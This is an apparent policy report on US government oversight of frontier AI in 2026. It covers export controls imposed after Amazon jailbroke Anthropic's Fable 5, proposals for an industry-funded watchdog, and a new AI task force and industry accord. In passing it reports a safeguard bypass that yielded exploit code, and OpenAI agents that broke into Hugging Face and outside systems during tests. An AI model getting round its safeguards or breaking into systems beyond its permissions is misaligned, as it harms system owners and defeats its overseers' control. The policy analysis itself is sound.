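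Anthropic's technical objection was that Fable 5 had done nothing unusual in Amazon's tests. The model had identified some software flaws and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it. She told the Washington Examiner that the report covered only publicly known flaws and ones the researchers had planted, and called the government's response a "misread".

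Anthropic's comparison is fairly strong evidence that Amazon had not shown a new danger, but weaker evidence that there was none. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake. The comparison also covers only the examples in the report. Someone who gets past a safeguard once may get further by persisting, and would be using a model much better at hacking than the others on Anthropic's list. Officials could reasonably have worried about that, but they could also have tested for it.

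The government's stated reasons are hard to reconcile. Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, David Sacks, the President's adviser, said Amodei had refused to fix the bypass, and a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". But *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who gave another reason, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations about the bypass.

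An official gave Axios a third explanation, that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. If that was the main reason, a promise on Friday afternoon to repair the safeguards might have changed nothing, because Anthropic couldn't patch the government's computers.

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why Lutnick also restricted Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and was available only to chosen partners. Concern about who those partners were, or who might steal their access, would explain the restriction better.

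### The request to OpenAI

Officials had told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would have to go through the administration. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 seems to have been the next to reach it. This time the White House secured a limited launch, on 26 June, by requesting it rather than sending an export control letter.

In a public statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called the limited launch a "short-term step" and "the strongest path to broader availability". According to Gold, the company also objected that the government's approach was not sustainable, which is closer to what Altman told employees. The limits ended on 8 July. OpenAI had an easier time than Anthropic, partly because no customer had yet built anything on GPT-5.6, so nobody lost a product they were using.

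On the day of the limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get permission. The sequence of events supports this. Anthropic had a specific fault to fix, however minor, while OpenAI had no published fault or standard it could use to argue that its model was ready.

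### How the controls ended

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, which suggests that officials cared more about who was using the model than about the quality of its safeguards.

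Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. While the controls were in place, Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more of the harmless requests that programmers make during routine coding.

Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will assign technical staff to work with government testers and provide computing power for their research. These commitments strengthen oversight, but they apply to only one developer, and Anthropic made them in a private negotiation after the government had shut down its best product.

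Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the administration's executive order, which had disclaimed any licensing four weeks earlier. Asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's pathway. He also presented the restrictions as a step towards objective standards across the government, according to Swift's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (2026).

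### Testers and enforcers in one department

The warning reached the Treasury, which had no power to act on it. Commerce had that power, while CAISI and the NSA had the testing skill. Bessent and Cairncross, who both pressed Amodei on the calls, were also at odds with each other, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). These divisions could suggest that one department should have had the whole job.

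CAISI and the export control bureau already belonged to the same department, so Lutnick could have asked his own testers to compare Fable 5 with a few older models before he signed the letter, without anyone else's consent. Either he didn't ask or he has kept the answer private. A rule requiring a written finding from a qualified tester before anyone restricts a model might have fixed this, whichever department held the power, but merging offices would not have.

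Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, similarly distinguishes between creating an evaluator and creating the authority to act on its findings, and wants Congress to do both. He also points out that the lack of a process benefited Amazon, which sells its own AI models and invests in Anthropic. A private report from Amazon's chief executive to a Cabinet secretary set off a worldwide shutdown. Jassy may have acted entirely in good faith, but another executive might not, and officials without a test result would have trouble telling the difference.

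### The argument for speed

Officials can answer that they had no time for any of this, since a thorough evaluation takes weeks. Fable 5 was open to the public, and if Amazon's method really gave access to the full hacking ability of Mythos, every hour of delay increased the risk of an attack. They can also argue that because the government could reverse a mistaken shutdown but nobody can undo a break-in at a bank or a hospital, it is reasonable to act on a fairly small chance that the warning is right.

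The argument justifies a short pause better than it justifies what happened. Testers could have learned whether models already on sale matched Amazon's examples by running the same examples on those models, without a full evaluation. Anthropic said on the evening of 12 June that it had already found the same level of capability in GPT-5.5. Government testers could probably have checked that over the weekend. Rasser proposes a 72-hour emergency review, which he thinks is feasible because testers would be checking one specific claim against results they already have from before the release. A temporary order could follow, and would lapse unless the agency produced a written determination within 30 days.

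The letter was also poorly matched to the emergency. Read literally, it left American hackers free to use the jailbreak, and it stopped them only because Anthropic couldn't separate Americans from foreigners. And a shutdown is not fully reversible. The British MP Al Carns said that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Nolan reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, concluded that a country can be cut off from infrastructure that others control.

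The order also harmed security. For two weeks, the Glasswing partners who had been using Mythos 5 for defence lost access to it, while attackers could still use every model that Anthropic had found able to match Amazon's examples.

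## The Treasury as lead, and the plan for an industry-funded watchdog

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already been dealing with AI developers for two months when Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached him in June. This was new work for a finance ministry. In December 2025, the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of financial regulators that Bessent chairs, had recommended looking for "regulatory impediments" that kept banks from adopting AI, according to FedScoop. Four months later, Bessent was warning banks about the risks AI posed to them.

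### How the Treasury became involved

Mueller (2026) reports in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* that financial institutions had warned officials that advanced models could leave the Federal Reserve's payment systems vulnerable, and that these warnings helped draw Bessent into AI policy. Banks use these systems to send money to each other. The largest, Fedwire, moves more than $4 trillion on an average day. The banks feared an outage, which an attacker could cause without stealing any money. In February 2021 an operational error at the Fed took Fedwire and several other services down for hours. The Fed restored them the same day, but it might not be able to do so if an attacker were trying to keep them down.

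The Treasury also uses these systems, because the Fed handles the government's payments, including Social Security benefits and interest on the national debt. Bessent therefore had a practical reason to call in the bank chiefs on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Bloomberg noted that many of the executives were already in Washington for an industry gathering, so the meeting was a little less dramatic than it sounded.

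Bessent soon took the warning to the public. According to Fox News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent warns Americans about AI-driven bank account hacks*, he described a "step change" in the power of one model, expected the same from other developers, and said the AI companies "are working with us". According to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, he sided in May with White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross against David Sacks in supporting government reviews of new models. The June order made the Treasury a joint lead.

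Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Bessent the next day. She argued that the administration's deregulation was leaving the financial system dangerously exposed just as Anthropic prepared to release more models like Mythos, according to the committee's summary, *Warren Presses Secretary Bessent on Cybersecurity Resilience of Financial Sector* (2026). Bessent was trying to protect banks from AI-assisted hackers, and the government was making that harder by loosening its supervision of the banks' own defences.

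Bessent also dealt with AI in his economic talks with China. In June he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead, according to Seth's *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). By mid-September he was willing to discuss the technology's risks with Beijing, as PYMNTS's *Bessent Says US May Discuss AI Risks With China* (2026) reported. On 20 September he met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks that focused heavily on AI. The American side proposed a regular dialogue and a way for the two countries to notify each other of AI safety problems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says Treasury’s Scott Bessent will not be his AI czar* (2026).

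A finance minister can negotiate such a mechanism, but running it takes different skills. If Beijing reported that an AI agent had escaped from a Chinese laboratory, someone in Washington would have to judge quickly how serious the escape was.

### What the Treasury has to offer

The Treasury's ties to banks and their supervisors are its best qualification. One supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, is a bureau of the Treasury, though it has considerable independence. A 1962 law lets federal bank regulators examine outside companies that do certain work for banks, such as bookkeeping and data processing. It is unclear whether the law covers a general-purpose AI model. If it does, a regulator could examine a developer whose model a bank relies on, but only the service the bank uses.

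The department also has experience of financial cyber defence, including running exercises in which banks rehearse for attacks. Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* describes a glossary of AI terms and a framework for managing AI risks in financial firms, both of which the department produced with industry partners. This work covers how banks can use AI safely, but not whether a new model can break into a bank's systems.

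A developer asked to hand over an unreleased model would also worry about the Treasury's security record. In December 2024 the department told Congress that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had got into its workstations through a contractor's software.

Some of the Treasury's legal powers could affect AI developers indirectly. Funds from the Gulf states have invested in several leading American developers. The committee on foreign investment, which Bessent chairs, can impose security conditions on such a deal if it gives the investor a board seat or access to private technical information, but it can't use the deal to demand a safety test of every model the company builds afterwards.

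Sanctions are better suited to foreign developers. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that in July Bessent said the government would investigate whether Chinese companies were stealing American developers' technology. Sanctions could cut a Chinese developer off from dollars and American customers, but couldn't recall an open-weight model it had already released.

Bessent's rank may have mattered more than any of these powers. Company heads and other cabinet members take a Treasury Secretary's calls. He also has to answer to Congress in public, which White House advisers often avoid, and he drew more attention there than any director of CAISI could have. When he testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, members of both parties pressed him about AI, according to *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026).

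### What the Treasury lacks

There is no public sign that the Treasury has hired a team to test frontier models. It can borrow testers from the NSA or CAISI, but then it only passes on their results and decides what to do about them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) rules out the Treasury as the supervisor of a new AI body because the department "lacks technical adjacency", meaning that none of its ordinary work is close to testing models.

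A second problem is the Treasury's remit, which plainly covers a bank heist or a payments outage but not a model helping someone grow a pathogen, even though a pandemic would be very bad for the economy.

The department is also too close to the markets. In July it had a draft report warning of extensive risks to the economy if the AI market repeated the dotcom bubble, according to PYMNTS's *US Treasury Report Warns AI Bubble Could Trigger Economic Shockwaves* (2026). The Treasury also has to borrow from investors. In *Who would you give your money to, hyperscalers or the U.S. government?*, Vigna (2026) describes the government and the AI industry as two "monster debtors" competing for credit. A Treasury Secretary who delays an important model could set off a fall in share prices that he would then have to manage.

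So far the evidence on this conflict is mixed. Bessent pressed Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June, so concern for the industry's investors didn't stop him then. A month later, officials hurried to give AI companies clearer rules after a new Chinese model set off a sell-off in AI shares, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Clearer rules were a good idea anyway, but a fall in share prices is an odd reason to speed up safety policy.

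### Two proposals in July

The rules officials were working on would have moved much of the testing out of government. In finance, a private body called the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) polices American brokerage firms. The industry funds FINRA and helps to run it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. A body set up this way is called a self-regulatory organisation.

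Thomas had suggested a similar body for AI in April. In June Google adopted the structure in a policy paper. The idea attracted wide attention on 14 July, when Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a "Standards Body" for frontier AI.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body choose a set of benchmarks and count any model that passes certain thresholds on them as frontier-class. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for testing up to 30 days before release. The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other dangerous abilities, as well as signs that an AI agent was deceiving people or getting round its safeguards. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before anyone could offer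 them in the United States. The administration's August framework, by contrast, exempts open-weight models.

Hassabis proposes that the body update its tests about every three months. It would write the first tests with the developers, then learn to write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger grew, it could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

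Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog's board to have an independent majority and hoped it would be operating before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He had spent months briefing the administration, other developers and European officials.

Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn reports that even David Sacks saw merit in it, because he preferred it to direct government regulation. This was a shift for Sacks, who had argued against government reviews in May. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a stronger authority, modelled on the aviation regulator, with the power to block unsafe models. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on much, including outside testing before release. Officials were privately admitting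 that a completely hands-off policy could not last.

Within days of the essay, Bloomberg reported that the administration had its own plan, which Bessent had helped develop. An independent regulator would vet AI models and, like FINRA, report to the SEC. Claims Journal adds that the proposal was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies tired of improvised decisions, and that both industries would help set the safety standards. Wiles was reviewing the proposal, which the President had not yet seen. It was unclear from the report how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would require.

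### How FINRA works, and what would carry over

A brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, and more than 3,000 firms belong. This requirement gives FINRA its power, because a firm it expels usually can't stay in business.

FINRA's members fund it through fees. FINRA reports each fee change to the SEC, and the change can take effect as soon as the SEC receives the filing. An SEC notice (2026) describes a change that took effect this way, filed on 28 April.

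FINRA's staff draft its rules, but most need the SEC's approval after a public comment period. In September, for example, the SEC let brokerages drop a requirement for a manager's sign-off on certain bulk orders, according to FINRA's *SEC Greenlights Rule Change on Bulk Investment Adviser Orders Approval* (2026). Approved rules bind every FINRA member.

Examiners then visit the firms, read their records and look for violations. If they find a serious one, FINRA can fine the firm, suspend it or expel it. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC also inspects FINRA and can rewrite its rules.

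Thomas works out in more detail than Hassabis how an AI version might operate:

| Part | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Thomas's design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Brokerages that deal with the public | Developers of models above a benchmark threshold; voluntary at first | Developers with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ operations; compulsory |
| Money | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | A charge on companies that supply computing power |
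| Board | 12 public governors, 10 from industry | Independent majority | Independent majority of two or three |
| Rules | FINRA drafts; SEC approves | The body sets the tests | The body drafts; the supervisor approves, or writes its own if the body fails to act |
| Checks | Periodic examinations | Tests up to 30 days before release | Tests and audits throughout a model's life, including models used only in-house |
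| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US release without a pass | Extra tests or monitoring; the supervisor handles large fines and suspensions |
| Supervisor | SEC | The federal government; no agency named | A new agency built around CAISI |

The comparison with FINRA is weakest on what it checks and when. FINRA mostly examines how firms already in business treat their customers and keep their records, while a body that tests products before they can be sold is more like a drug regulator. FINRA's examinations are also years apart. It is moving some firms from a four-year cycle to a six-year one, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*, and a frontier model would be obsolete long before its next examination.

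Thomas's audits would also reach models that developers use only internally, which the June order ignores.

### Pay, speed and expertise

The most concrete argument for a private body is that it could pay competitive salaries. Thomas puts the cost of a good AI engineer at about $1 million a year, while the ordinary federal pay scale stops at roughly $200,000. CAISI's entire reported allocation of $10 million would pay for ten such engineers and leave nothing for computing. In theory, Congress could let a government agency pay as much and charge the industry for it. Thomas doubts that Congress would, because it has never given a direct regulator both powers together, but has repeatedly given them to self-regulatory bodies in finance and energy.

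Money alone won't solve the staffing problem, because a watchdog would have to compete with its own members to hire from the same few hundred people. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, complains in a *Lawfare Daily* discussion (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) that developers hire the competent auditors and then ask why there are no competent outside auditors.

The watchdog could keep its staff knowledgeable by copying FINRA, which requires its regulatory staff to take the same qualification exams and continuing education as the people they regulate (FINRA, 2026). Thomas also suggests a professional licence for the safety officers inside AI companies. Officers could lose the licence for approving a dishonest evaluation, but could take it to another employer if they resigned in protest.

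Supporters also expect a private body to be fast. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves faster than federal rulemaking. This is true, but FINRA's rules still pass through a federal agency. The law gives the SEC 45 days to act on most of them and lets it extend the process to 240 days, which is longer than some models stay at the frontier. An AI body would be faster only if it could change its tests without needing approval each time. Congress could allow that by having the supervisor approve the method for choosing tests and leaving the individual tests to the staff.

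The members also might not want to move quickly. Thomas points out that their best strategy is to write one set of rules that satisfies the law and then stop. The supervisor would therefore need the power to set a deadline and impose its own rule if the members missed it.

### The risk of capture

FINRA's record is open to criticism. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG works for securities litigation firms, so it may be inclined to see misconduct, but it is still surprising that FINRA labelled no brokerages at all. The chairman of FINRA's board, Scott Curtis,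 is the chief operating officer of a large brokerage, Raymond James Financial, and called himself "a firm believer" in self-regulation at a conference (FINRA, 2026).

An AI body would depend more on each member than FINRA does. FINRA has thousands of members, so it can offend any one of them without much risk. An AI body might have half a dozen, and losing the fees or cooperation of one could leave it unable to do its job.

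Thomas's answer is to charge the companies that supply computing power, who would pass the cost on to all their customers. But the largest suppliers are Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Google builds frontier models itself, and the other two have invested heavily in Anthropic and OpenAI, so the charge would spread the cost more widely without making the funders much more independent.

He also expects rivalry to help, because every developer wants its competitors examined. Rivalry should help with a rule that hurts one company more than the others, but it would do little for a rule that all of them dislike, such as a limit on using their best models in-house.

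*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, compares industry funding to the market for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies that issued bonds paid the agencies that rated them. The three authors do not consider an independent majority on the board enough, and would split the work among separate institutions. Neutral money would pay for the standards, the industry would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest organisations would run the evaluations. Each developer would commit both funding and access to its models, including unreleased ones, in a single multi-year agreement, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

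This protects against capture better than counting board seats does, but it leaves open who would supply the neutral money. It also requires several institutions to cooperate, and the government currently has trouble getting two offices of the same department to do so.

Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader…*, is more sceptical and argues from finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. FINRA works alongside the SEC, which can investigate and punish brokerages directly. AI has no such agency yet, so a private body would start out as the main regulator.

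### The supervisor

A government agency would still have to supervise a private watchdog, so the question of which agency should lead remains. The proposals differ on which one should do it.

The SEC has long experience with self-regulatory bodies. Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing, so Kahn is wrong to call the SEC the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to supervise such bodies. The SEC's authority covers securities, not AI models. Thomas adds that it has neither the technical expertise nor the security clearances to judge tests for cyber or biological threats. It could demand information from a developer that sold shares to the public, but that information is for investors, who may accept a dangerous model if it is profitable.

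By September the plan may have changed. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, describes a Treasury proposal for the body to report to a Treasury official. That would put supervision in a department with no known testers and a large interest in the markets. Thomas prefers to move CAISI's testing staff out of NIST, because NIST is not a regulator, and into a new agency within the Commerce Department.

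The President would control whichever agency took the lead. In June 2026 the Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President can dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress had meant to be independent. Gadinis concludes that every proposed AI regulator ultimately answers to an official whom the President can fire. Thomas concludes from the same ruling that if no agency is independent any more, the best place left to look for independence is a private board whose members the President can't remove.

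Under the Constitution's private nondelegation doctrine, a private body can't exercise government power unless a government agency has the last word. In November 2024, a federal appeals court applied the doctrine in ruling that FINRA could not use a fast procedure to expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. A private AI watchdog could face the same obstacle if it tried to bar a dangerous model immediately.

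The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which defends free enterprise in court, goes further and argues that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because "the presidency can’t be privatized". Courts have not accepted this, and Congress has relied on such bodies for decades. But it is hard for an AI watchdog to be both constitutional and independent of the President. To satisfy the courts, its supervisor must be able to overrule it, and the President can fire the supervisor. Thomas wants staggered terms for the board, public reasons for each intervention, and judicial review. These would make interference slower and more visible but wouldn't prevent it.

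History suggests that the supervisor would gain power over time anyway. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, recounts that FINRA's predecessor began with much more freedom. Congress expanded the SEC's authority in 1975 after the arrangement left gaps, and the SEC also came to use informal pressure to get its way. If a government created an AI watchdog to avoid choosing a regulator, the agency supervising the watchdog would probably become the regulator.

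Gadinis would copy the way accounting standards are set rather than create a new regulator. A London committee of accountants began writing international standards in 1973. In 2001 its successor became independent of the profession, with full-time members paid by a foundation. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. An equivalent body for AI would set safety standards for developers, and auditors would check whether developers met them. This would be useful, but accounting standards have force because governments require companies to follow them. Without a similar requirement for AI, a developer that failed its audit could still release its model and dispute the result later.

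### The doubts of foreign governments

Nguyen and colleagues expect officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American body funded by American companies decide what counts as safe. They propose reserving seats for allied governments from the start. Thomas would let foreign developers sell in the United States if they followed the rules, but give them no vote or seat. He wouldn't want a Chinese company testing Mythos's hacking abilities, and Congress wouldn't allow it.

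These positions conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns governments and the other companies. Britain could have a seat without Moonshot getting one. For the long run, Thomas supports Google's idea that each country should test its own developers' models and accept other countries' results.

Foreign governments may also follow the body's decisions without having a say in it. Kahn notes that many countries already rely on American decisions about drug safety. But the American drug regulator is a public agency that earned that trust over decades. Kahn also points out that rules about access to the American market would not reach a model that a foreign government built for its own armed forces.

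Classified findings would strain allies' trust the most. Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on three levels of disclosure: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details for officials with clearance. They expect the secrecy to spread without this agreement.

### The stalled order

In August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported, citing two people who had seen the draft, that administration officials had been circulating an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for developers of the most advanced models. By then the order had stalled.

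On 14 September the President wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as Gadinis quotes him. This view left little room for an independent board. By early December there was no sign that he had signed the order, and it looked very unlikely that the body would be working before the end of the year, as Hassabis had hoped.

Thomas thinks a full version needs a statute, not just an order, because only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the body's rules the force of law. Until then, the President could use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers and shield it from antitrust law. He could also require companies that sell AI to the government to follow the body's standards.

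The antitrust shield matters because, without it, AI companies that agreed to slow down together could face an antitrust case. By the autumn, Altman and Amodei were calling for frontier model development to slow down. International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026) reports that Bessent responded in an interview that "they should slow down". He compared them to Hannibal Lecter, the fictional murderer, asking someone to stop him. Each company is free to slow down alone, but it would fall behind the others. A watchdog of the kind Bessent had helped to design could have given them a lawful way to try slowing down together.

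### The White House job

In mid-September the President said he would appoint an AI adviser, or "AI czar". Three people familiar with the matter told Gold and Talcott (2026) that Bessent was emerging as a front-runner (*Bessent eyed for Trump’s ‘AI czar’*, 22 September). He had just led the AI talks with China and had dealt with both the banks and the developers since April. The role would have suited the way he worked, because most of his influence over AI came from his own standing and very little from the Treasury's legal powers.

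Three days later the President ruled it out, writing that Bessent "doesn't want to" take the job and was doing too well at the Treasury to move, according to The Straits Times. In October he put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of the new AI task force. Clayton had supervised FINRA as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. By the end of October, DiMolfetta was describing the task force as the body shaping the government's relationship with developers.

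## The task force under the Director of National Intelligence

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on Truth Social on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge. Four months earlier, his executive order had given the Treasury, the NSA and CISA the lead on testing new models.

Clayton has three vice chairs. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. Emil Michael is a defence undersecretary and the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and Treasury Secretary Bessent also serve on the task force, according to Riley's *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (2026). David Sacks and Condoleezza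 Rice, a former Secretary of State, advise from outside government. The President also wants the group to hear from consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

The government's shortage of people who can test models is partly a hiring problem, which may explain Kupor's inclusion. The June order had already given his office 60 days to expand a programme that recruits cybersecurity specialists.

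### The charter and the 120 days

The group adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), this started a 120-day countdown, which would end on 12 February 2027.

By then the task force has to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Trump unveils AI task force*. The report will also cover how the government handles the disclosure of security breaches. The administration asked the new group in October to define the federal government's responsibilities, although it had already divided the work among agencies in June.

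The charter requires the group to plan for "SI-enabled threats to our society" (SI is super intelligence, the administration's term for AI) while preventing "overregulation and regulatory capture that would stifle innovation and competition". This still allows some regulation. Riley reports that the group's recommendations on security breaches will cover how agencies can respond better under their existing powers. That is a tighter limit, because such advice can't create a power to stop a release.

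The reference to capture is strange because the task force's main project so far is a scheme under which AI companies oversee themselves. Capture means that a regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates, and the usual protection against it is an overseer that doesn't depend on them.

### What the office brings and what Clayton brings

The office gives the task force access to classified information. Clayton can ask 18 intelligence organisations what Chinese developers are building, who is trying to steal American models and which hackers are already using those models. His job also gives him a regular way to warn the President.

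But the office has no legal power over AI developers and does not house the government's model testers. White House officials wanted to build a testing centre there in May, but the October arrangement makes the director chair of the task force without creating the centre. A presidential memorandum in June also told the office, the FBI and the National Cyber Director's office to keep up "deep, proactive" partnerships with AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

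Clayton has experience regulating companies, which is rare in an intelligence chief. He chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and had to handle the agency's own late disclosure of a security breach. Four months after taking over, he announced that hackers had broken into the SEC's database of company filings the year before and might have traded on what they found. The following February, the SEC issued guidance telling public companies to inform investors promptly about serious cyber incidents. It did not set a fixed deadline until 2023, after he had left, when it gave companies four business days to disclose an incident once they decide it is material.

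This is useful preparation for deciding when an AI company should report that one of its agents has broken into someone else's network. It may also be a sign that Clayton would issue guidance before binding rules.

If Clayton left, the office would lose this experience. The next Director of National Intelligence would still have access to classified information and lead the 18 intelligence organisations, but might be unfamiliar with disclosure rules. Clayton had also been Director for only about two months when the President gave him the AI job.

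Clayton has already taken a side in one dispute that affects testing. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, arguing that new models need more time for proper evaluation. Clayton told CNBC, "I don't think any American should think that that's a good strategy", and told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". An official whose job is to watch China could be expected to hold that view, and he could consistently reject a general slowdown while supporting a 30-day review of each model. But he is also coordinating the government's work on AI risk, and before his own study of the risks was written, he rejected a proposal meant to give evaluators more time.

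### The accord of 29 September

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence five days before the President announced the task force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks that each company training and deploying frontier models should set up.

| Layer | Who does the work | What they do |
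| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls | The developer's staff | Monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep it from breaking into other systems |
| Internal checks | A team inside the company | Confirm that the controls work and that staff fix the problems found |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work |
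| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from the teams and the auditors; make sure the company fixes problems |

The accord covers more than the June order. The order defines a covered frontier model by its hacking ability, while the accord also includes biological and chemical risks. The accord also applies during training, so it should reach a model that a company uses in-house for months before offering it to anyone. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests, and working controls might have stopped them.

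The government's part is much smaller. Every layer is either inside the company or hired by it, and the auditors' reports go to the company's directors. The accord does not put an official in charge of approving the auditor or deciding what happens after a bad report. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, so they will be helping to write the standards they are audited against.

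The design closely resembles the way American public companies check their accounts. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron fraud, management must maintain controls over financial reporting, an outside auditor checks the books, and a committee of independent directors hires the auditor. Clayton knows this system well because the SEC enforces it. The system works as well as it does because the law backs it, whereas the accord creates no legal requirements. An executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison. A separate board inspects the auditors, who can't sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and investors can read the auditor's opinion.

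Checking a company's controls is also different from testing its model. An auditor could correctly conclude that a developer monitors its models carefully and fixes the problems it finds, without learning whether the newest model could help a novice grow a pathogen. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" allows a company to hire someone to test the model itself, but the company could presumably choose to have its paperwork inspected instead.

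The most promising layer is the board committee. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI had people who noticed the danger but needed someone who would listen to them and could overrule the executives. An independent committee that gets reports directly from the safety teams and the auditors could do that, but its effectiveness would depend on who the directors are and how willing they are to delay a product.

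Both supporters and sceptics signed the document. The President compared it to "a constitution", called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", and the text allows for that reading, because the signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, says he thinks self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust will also require the companies to work with the government.

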